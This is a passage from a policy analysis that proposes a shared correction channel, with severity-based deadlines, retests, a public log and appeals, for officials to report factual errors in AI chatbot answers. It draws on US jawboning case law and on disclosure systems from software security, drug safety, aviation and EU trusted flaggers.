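The closest precedent for the clerk is the Ninth Circuit's *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023). Twitter had given election officials in at least 38 states a fast route for reporting posts. California's election office used it to report a post by Rogan O'Handley, a lawyer and commentator, who had called election fraud "rampant" and demanded an audit of every ballot in the state. Twitter labelled the post and later suspended his account after further strikes. He sued the state and the company, and lost. The appeals court held that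 the office had attached no reward or penalty to its request, which Twitter was free to refuse. The court saw nothing wrong with Twitter giving officials' reports priority, since Twitter's employees still judged each post under the company's rules.

O'Handley's petition to the Supreme Court in *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023) described the office's reporting of his post as state censorship of political speech. His objection was stronger than any that could be made to reporting a wrong date for Maria's deadline. The office knew whether California audits its votes, but it had no authority to determine the extent of fraud nationwide, and his call for an audit was a political demand. If an office may lawfully report that post, it can surely report a wrong date. The ruling binds only federal courts in nine western states, which don't include Maria's, but *Vullo* also leaves officials free to persuade.

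The clerk's sample report does well on the four questions. It is polite and mentions no penalty, and she has no power over the company. "Urgent until 19 October" gives the date when a correction stops being useful, not an ultimatum. Her plan to post a public warning is probably safe too, because in *Vullo* the Supreme Court cited an earlier ruling in which a court doubted that official criticism violates anyone's rights if it doesn't threaten a sanction.

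The clerk could still undermine her request by making it sound like a threat. *jawboning*, by Masnick and Gellis, describes a sheriff who wrote to credit card companies on official letterhead, used the words "cease and desist" and demanded a contact person within a week. A court treated the letter as a threat. The clerk should also avoid copying in the county attorney, who in some states can go to court over false voting information.

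Bailey's letters look much worse by the same standard. He could sue the companies, he named the law he might use, and he raised the possibility that they could lose a legal protection. His office had also helped bring the *Murthy* case, in which it accused federal officials of pressuring companies over speech. No court seems to have ruled on his letters.

These precedents fit chatbots imperfectly, because they protect people whose speech an official tries to stop, and an answer from ExampleChat isn't any user's speech. The Supreme Court also held in *Murthy* that wanting to read someone else's posts doesn't by itself give social media users the right to sue. So if an official forced a company to give a false answer, the company might be the only party able to sue, and it might prefer to stay on good terms with the official. Whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output at all is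 unsettled. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026), Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that some of what developers do is expressive, and that neither extreme position is right.

The JAWBONE Act, a bill in Congress that explicitly names AI companies, would let people sue federal officials who coerce AI providers into suppressing speech. They could sue even if the attempt failed (Reason, *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats*, 2026). The Senate Commerce Committee passed the bill on 16 September, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026). The bill's ban covers only officers and employees of the United States, so it would not apply to a state attorney general or a county clerk.

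### Safeguards against bad requests

The most important safeguard is the freedom to refuse a correction without penalty. A company that fears an investigation can publish a request, give a reason for accepting it and still spread a falsehood. So can a company that hopes for a reward, as *Vullo* shows. A deployer can't create this safeguard by itself, particularly where the official who complains also regulates the company, as in India. But it can at least avoid applying every official correction automatically, because that would give up the independent judgement that the court relied on in *O'Handley*.

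Publishing requests would make abuse easier to spot. California's election office announced that platforms had removed 98% of the nearly 300 posts it reported around the 2020 election. The office may have chosen its targets carefully, or the platforms may have complied without checking, and no one can tell which without seeing the requests. The JAWBONE Act would make federal agencies log some of their contacts with companies and put some of them on a public website. Masnick and Gellis expect compliance to be a nuisance, but they also expect the logs to show that most contacts are routine. But a public log entry about Maria's deadline could spread the wrong date or expose her chat. The company can limit both risks by removing her details and putting the right date first.

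Stating the reason for a correction takes little work, because the employee has already recorded one. Anyone can check a reason such as "The statute sets the deadline 15 days before the election." Readers should worry if the reason is "The state asked us to", especially if the claim is a finding or a judgement.

The right time for an appeal depends on the claim. When only five days remain to register, the company should correct the date as soon as it confirms the new one in the statute and hear objections afterwards, since a delay could do as much harm as an error. A change to an answer about vaccines and autism is less urgent, so the company can ask outside specialists first. Finding someone to appeal is harder, because nobody gets a notice when a chatbot's answer changes, whereas Twitter told O'Handley that it had suspended him. If only the office that requested a correction can appeal,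 the company will hear about corrections it wrongly refused but never about those it wrongly accepted. Anyone who can document the new answer should be able to challenge it.

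## Designing a structured correction channel

A structured correction channel would let the clerk send one short report about a wrong answer to every AI company concerned. Deadlines would depend on how much harm the error could do and how soon. Nobody seems to have built such a channel for election offices or health bodies, but most of the parts already exist in software security, medicine, aviation and the regulation of online platforms.

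### Software security

People who find a security hole in a program usually tell its maker privately. If they get no answer, they can ask a coordinator, such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, to step in. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker has a patch. CERT/CC can't force anyone to write a patch, so it relies mainly on this deadline to put pressure on makers.

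These deadlines are getting shorter because AI models now find flaws quickly. Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in other people's software, and used to give the maintainers 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. The company will aim to call in an outside coordinator if a maintainer hasn't replied after 15 days, and it allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic doesn't seem to set itself a similar deadline when someone reports a wrong answer from Claude.

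The system's main weakness is its backlog. The number of flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). The American standards agency NIST used to add severity scores and other details to every entry in a national database. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April NIST stopped trying to cover them all (NIST, 2026). It now works on entries that meet published criteria and reviews others if a user asks by email. CERT/CC may also decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or because CERT/CC is short of staff (CERT/CC, *An Overview of the Coordination Process*).

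Even a report that gets through may not lead to a patch. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for only 629, about one in eight. Hurrying is also risky. Hendrix and Faler link recent outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator to rushed patches.

Security researchers keep a flaw secret at first because publishing it also informs attackers. Hardly anyone can exploit the news that ExampleChat gives a wrong election deadline, and voters need that news at once. A correction channel should therefore use a coordinator and a deadline for fixes, as security disclosure does, but should not keep errors secret for weeks.

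### Drug reactions

Drug regulators put the main duty to report on the company. An American doctor can usually choose whether to report a suspected side effect. But once a drug company hears of one that is serious and missing from the label, it has 15 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the EU, companies have 15 days to report any serious reaction and 90 days to report non-serious ones. The FDA received roughly two million reports a year in the early 2020s.

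Most drug side effects never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Chatbot errors are probably reported no more completely, so a deployer that has received no complaints about registration deadlines shouldn't conclude that its chatbot's answers about them are right.

One good report to a correction channel can be enough to act on, because anyone can check it by asking the chatbot the same question 50 times and comparing the answers with the statute. Drug regulators, by contrast, usually need many reports to tell a side effect from a coincidence, since any one patient might have fallen ill anyway.

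### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how this led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. AI companies are now in the position of the airline that had the near miss. Several models can share an error, as with the outdated Arizona deadline, but a company that corrects its own model's answer has no duty to tell other companies.

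Pilots, controllers and mechanics report to NASA voluntarily, often about their own mistakes. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator, the FAA, waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person files within 10 days and meets some other conditions. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and combine reports about the same event. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023 and now usually gets more than 10,000 a month.

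NASA cannot correct anything itself, so it sends alerts to whoever can. It has issued about 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or about one for every 280. In one case, two official charts showed different directions for waiting aircraft to circle, and after NASA's alert the FAA gave a date for correcting them. The system's director once told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997 while reports reached record numbers.

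The clerk doesn't need the confidentiality NASA offers, because she is reporting someone else's mistake and her name and office make the report more credible. But someone who works for a deployer and knows that a reported error still hasn't been corrected may well need it.

### Trusted flaggers

According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, platforms in the EU must give priority to reports of illegal content from trusted flaggers, who have to be independent of the platforms and publish annual reports. The platform alone decides what to remove. The law requires it to decide "without undue delay" but sets no number of days.

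Results vary widely. The French child protection charity e-Enfance sent 1,946 such reports in 2025. According to e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* (2026), TikTok removed the content in 83% of its cases. X replied to all 65 of its reports but removed the content in only 15. Some platforms replied within hours, while others took weeks or never replied. In Germany, fraudsters posing as a bankrupt animal sanctuary sold €3 Temu shoes as "handmade" for €25. Facebook took seven days to react to the consumer federation's report, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*.

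The work also strains the flaggers' time and budgets. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed seven of these organisations. One had spent more than 200 hours on its application. The status brought no extra money, and every platform had its own form. One platform sent a link that expired after an hour and accepted ten web addresses at a time. The researchers didn't interview any platforms, but e-Enfance's report also describes the confusing variety of forms.

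When a platform deletes a post reported through a flagger system, both sides can confirm the deletion by looking at the page, but a correction channel for chatbots needs a retest to check that the error is fixed.

### Who runs the channel

The simplest arrangement is one shared desk for each subject. The desk would verify who filed each report, forward it to the companies and keep a record of it, while each company would decide what to do about its own answers. An association of state election officials could host the desk for elections, and a medicines regulator could host the one for drug doses. The Aviation Safety Reporting System is a good model for independence, because the FAA pays for it but NASA runs it.

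The main alternative is a separate desk at each company. A company could open one next week without waiting for its competitors, and its staff can see the usage data and change the system. Platforms have often chosen this route. Radel-Cormann (2026) reports in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* that a study for the European Commission found 47 voluntary flagger schemes, 31 of them run by platforms. But few local election offices could keep up with half a dozen company portals. Each company should still have a desk with someone on duty, but the shared desk would contact it, rather than each outside authority doing so.

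Companies could join voluntarily or because a law requires it. The German internet industry association eco wants to preserve voluntary cooperation and avoid duties that go beyond the DSA. *Trusted Flagger Guidelines* (2026), from the German digital industry association BVDW, calls for proportionate rules. In the United States, the Constitution is another reason to be cautious about requiring participation, because courts have allowed officials to report posts partly on the grounds that platforms could refuse. A voluntary promise may still have some legal force, since a company that advertises a deadline and ignores it could be deceiving its customers.

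A purely voluntary channel will tend to attract the companies that need it least. A reasonable compromise is for the law to require companies to acknowledge each report, decide whether to act on it and give a reason, but not to dictate what they decide. X's record suggests that even a legal duty to prioritise reports doesn't guarantee results.

### Who may file

Anyone should be able to report an error, but the desk should handle reports from verified authorities first. The desk would verify each office by phone before the office needs to report anything, and register two named employees. It would also record which matters the office decides. For example, a county's entry would cover polling places, and the state election office's would cover registration deadlines. This setup should take the office about an hour.

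Companies have limited time to check reports, which is a reason to prioritise those from senders they trust. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that AI has made flaws easy to find and that the difficulty now is deciding which ones are real. He argues that outsiders can help with this only if the people receiving the reports already trust them. Verifying a sender's identity creates some of that trust, but the company still has to check the claim. There is also a case for treating all reports equally, since officials can be partisan and it was a Bluesky user, not an official, who got Google's AI Mode corrected.

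### What the form asks

The form can take the six required fields from FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws, and add fields for the correct answer, a source that proves it, and the date after which a correction is no longer useful. Anthropic similarly includes a suggested patch with its security reports when it can, to save maintainers time.

A short form with a telephone number is a better start than the longer form engineers would prefer, which would include every detail they need to reproduce the error. The desk can call with questions, as NASA's analysts do. Reporting can take a lot of time, and e-Enfance spends 60 to 75 minutes on an average report. At that rate, its 1,946 reports took roughly 2,000 to 2,400 hours, more than one employee works in a year.

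### Severity and deadlines

How fast a company has to act should depend on what people could lose by believing the answer, how many misleading answers the system will give, and how much time is left. If an error has no final date, the desk counts the misleading answers expected over 30 days.

| Severity | When it applies | Acknowledgement | Mitigation | Durable fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The answer could kill or seriously injure someone, or people could permanently lose something such as a vote and the system will give at least 1,000 misleading answers | 2 hours | 24 hours | 14 days |
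| Serious | The same kind of permanent loss, but fewer than 1,000 misleading answers | 12 hours | 3 days | 30 days |
| Ordinary | A loss that people can make good, such as a wasted trip | 3 working days | 14 days | 90 days |

If the answer stops mattering on a fixed date, the company should get no more than half of the remaining time for mitigation. The clerk reports the error on 15 October, four days before Maria's deadline, so the company has to remove the wrong date by the 17th. That is a Saturday, so the time limits for critical and serious errors have to count weekends.

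These figures are a starting point, and a trial might show that some are too strict. But 24 hours is realistic for mitigation. Google restored AI Mode's answer about the 2020 election in less than a day, and adding a line to a system prompt takes only hours.

If every report had the same deadline, like CERT/CC's 45 days, the deadline for a report filed on 15 October would expire on 29 November, almost four weeks after the election. A single deadline would, however, be easier to remember and harder to argue about.

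The clock should start when the report reaches the shared desk, which time-stamps it automatically. The trusted flaggers in Sekwenz and colleagues' workshop couldn't agree on whether to start it when they sent a report or when the platform confirmed it. Under CERT/CC's disclosure policy, the clock starts at the first report, but under its older overview, it starts at the first attempt to contact the maker.

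### An example with assumed figures

Suppose the state election office notices on 9 October, ten days before the deadline, that ExampleChat sometimes gives the old rule. If people in the state ask the app 20,000 questions a day about registration (an invented number) and 5.9% of the answers are misleading (IFPG's figure), the app would give 20,000 × 0.059 = 1,180 misleading answers a day, or 11,800 by the deadline.

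In general, if *q* is the number of questions a day, *p* the share of misleading answers, *T* the days left and *t* the days until mitigation, the number of misleading answers is

*N* = *qp*[*t* + *r*(*T* − *t*)].

Here *r* is the share of the misleading answers that the patch fails to stop. A perfect patch has an *r* of 0.

| What the company does | Misleading answers by the deadline |
|---|---|
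| Nothing | 11,800 |
| Perfect patch after 5 days | 5,900 |
| Perfect patch after 1 day | 1,180 |
| Patch after 1 day that misses a fifth of the errors | 3,304 |

A voter who misses the registration deadline can't vote in the election, and 11,800 misleading answers is far above the threshold of 1,000, so the error is critical and the company has 24 hours. The clerk's 50 runs give a plausible error rate of 1% to 17%, or between 2,000 and 34,000 misleading answers. Even the low end is above the threshold, so the company can start work before it measures the rate more closely.

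Far fewer people would lose their vote, since many of those who ask have already registered or will check the date elsewhere. If one misleading answer in 50 stopped somebody from registering, 236 people would lose their vote if nothing were done, and about 24 would if a perfect patch were made after one day.

On its own, the county clerk's report would count as serious, not critical. If Harrison County's voters ask the app 20 questions a day and 6% of the answers are wrong, it will mislead roughly five voters in four days. But the deadline is the same across the state, so the desk should combine her report with any others about that deadline and calculate one total, much as NASA combines reports of the same event.

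Only the deployer knows how many people ask, so the desk should set the level from an estimate, which the deployer can get lowered by showing its usage figures. Letting deployers set the level themselves would use better data, but they would have a reason to choose a low one.

### Forwarding the report

The desk should send every report to all the companies whose products might make the same error, including those the clerk never tested. Each company would reply whether its product is affected, unaffected or already corrected. FLARE-AI instead lets the reporter choose the recipients. This avoids needless alerts, but a clerk who has seen one wrong answer in one app has no good basis for choosing.

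Companies may not want competitors to read about their failures, so the desk can leave the product's name out of the copies it sends to other companies, just as NASA removes identifying details from its alerts. It should send reports by email as well as in machine-readable form, because Longpre and colleagues warn that a system built around machine-readable files may favour large organisations. Developers would have to pass the report on to their API customers, since a customer such as the county library may not be on the desk's list.

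### The retest

When a company announces a fix, the clerk should have two days to run her acceptance test, including some questions the company hasn't seen. If she confirms the fix, the desk would close the case. Otherwise, it would mark the case "unconfirmed". If the old date comes back, the case would reopen at its previous level without a new form.

The company could run the tests itself. It can try thousands of phrasings overnight and check accounts that haven't received the patch yet, which a county office can't. But it would be testing its own work, so it should publish its counts and the clerk should check a small sample. If the clerk's office has no time, the desk could do this instead.

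The sample should include other locations. Some platforms respond to e-Enfance's reports by blocking the content only for people in France, and a chatbot patch could be limited by location in the same way. A voter who asks about Harrison County while travelling would still get the wrong date.

### The public log

For each report, the desk would publish the right answer, the products affected, the severity, when each step happened, and whether the company corrected the wrong answer or suppressed it. A company that refuses a correction would have to give its reason.

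Software companies would probably prefer to keep each case private until they have fixed it, as they do with security holes. Privacy makes sense for a false accusation against a named person, because a public entry would spread it, and for any answer that someone could use to hurt people. Wrong dates and addresses don't need that protection. A company can also publish totals while withholding the details of open cases, as Anthropic does in its public record of the security flaws it has reported.

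An independent body should keep the log. One trusted flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that it had sent dozens of reports but found perhaps fewer than ten of them in the EU's public database, which relies on platforms to submit entries.

### Appeals

The clerk should be able to appeal if the company refuses a correction, and the company should be able to appeal if it thinks she is wrong or the severity rating is too high. Two people could decide most cases, one who knows the subject and one who can test AI systems. They would have 24 hours to decide on a critical error. Until then, the app would send voters to the official page without stating a date, so neither side would gain by delaying.

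The panel would publish its opinion, but the company wouldn't have to follow it. A court or regulator could give a binding decision and would have more legitimacy, which matters when the dispute concerns a person's reputation. But its decision would usually come too late if the dispute were about a deadline.

### A dangerous dose

Suppose, again with invented figures, that parents ask ExampleChat 500 questions a day about a fever medicine for children, and 1% of the answers confuse milligrams with millilitres. The app would give five dangerous answers a day, or 150 in 30 days. That is far below 1,000, but the error is critical because one of those answers could kill a child.

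Several parts of the channel would work differently:

- **Filing.** Poison centres, hospital pharmacists and medicines regulators would be the verified bodies. The form would also ask for the country and the strength of the product, because both can change the right dose.
- **Checking.** The dose on an approved label is a fact that a regulator has decided, so the company can act on it at once. A medical society's advice to depart from the label is a finding, and the company should ask a second specialist.
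- **Mitigation.** Suppression is usually the right first step. The app can stop stating the dose within hours and tell parents to read the label or call a pharmacist. It should include the number of a poison centre, since a parent may be asking at two in the morning after giving too much.
- **Retest.** Testers would vary the child's age and weight, the brand, and the unit of measurement.
- **Log.** The entry would give the right dose and leave out the wrong one, in case someone copies it.

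Unlike an error about a voting deadline, this one remains dangerous for as long as the medicine is on sale, so the desk should repeat the test every month and after each new model, with no end date. If a child has already taken the wrong dose, the doctor can also report it to the medicines regulator. The FDA's system, for example, accepts reports of medication errors as well as side effects.

### Objections

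A national body or a group of large companies could afford a correction desk. If the desk received 5,000 reports a year and spent 75 minutes on each, the work would take 6,250 hours, which is about four full-time jobs. Night and weekend cover before elections would add several more. The greater danger is that the cost falls on the offices that file reports, as it has on trusted flaggers. Anyone who funds a desk should also pay for those offices' time, or at least keep the form short enough that they don't need the money.

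**Weak reports would flood the channel.** This has already happened in software. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool with billions of installations. His *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) describes AI-written reports with invented functions and crashes that never occurred. On 1 February, he stopped paying rewards for reports. Later reports were much better, but they kept coming, and each takes hours or days to assess. He also quotes an estimate by the security company Contrast Security that it would take $128,000 worth of staff time to review the 3,560 findings from a $315 AI scan of one large application.

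AI could write complaints about chatbots just as easily. Factual errors are easier to screen than security flaws, because software can ask the chatbot the reported question 50 times and compare the answers with the proposed correction before anyone reads the report. The desk should pay no rewards, merge duplicates and publish its rules for setting reports aside, as NIST does. Intermediaries can also filter a lot of material. The French flagger Point de Contact received 122,317 reports in 2025 and classified 45,086 items as illegal, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). Overall, 97% of the illegal content was removed.

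**Interested parties would misuse the channel.** A campaign could file against an accurate answer about its candidate, and a drug company could ask for a milder description of a side effect. The register limits this by recording which matters each body decides, so a county's report about vaccines would get no priority. Filers should also declare any interest in the answer, and those who repeatedly send false corrections should lose their status. The European Commission proposes similar penalties for trusted flaggers in draft guidelines, according to The Brussels Times' *EU to tighten oversight of trusted flaggers for illegal online content*. These rules would not stop a state election office from lying about its own deadline, but the log would show that it had.

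The objection most likely to keep companies out is that a public log would help people sue them. Robby Starbuck's suit against Google showed that earlier complaints can help prove a company knew about an error, and a log would record that knowledge for every case. But the clerk's email is already such a record, so the log adds less risk than it appears to.

Lawmakers could reduce the risk further. Under American drug rules, a company's report isn't necessarily an admission that its drug caused the reaction, and the same could apply to an entry in the log. A stronger version, modeled on the FAA's waiver, would give companies that meet their deadlines some protection from penalties. People harmed by the error should keep their right to sue, because otherwise the channel would encourage companies to join by denying victims a remedy.

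### Proposals and pilots

FLARE-AI is the closest thing to a pilot. It has a working demonstration, but it covers only the report form and the forwarding of reports, and it sets no deadlines.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on trusted flaggers on 29 May 2026 and took comments until 10 July. They would advise platforms on the technical measures needed to handle flaggers' reports promptly, and the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of the year. e-Enfance, a trusted flagger, wants platforms to acknowledge each report immediately, state a maximum processing time and give reasons for their decisions. None of this would cover a factual error such as a wrong deadline. In the United States, no company seems to have published the logs that attorneys general asked for in December 2025.

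A small first trial could run for the last 60 days of the campaign before Kentucky and Mississippi elect governors in November 2027. The two states' election offices could file error reports under fixed deadlines with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have arrangements with Democracy Works. Testers could put the same questions to these companies' chatbots and to chatbots from companies outside the trial, then compare how long errors last.
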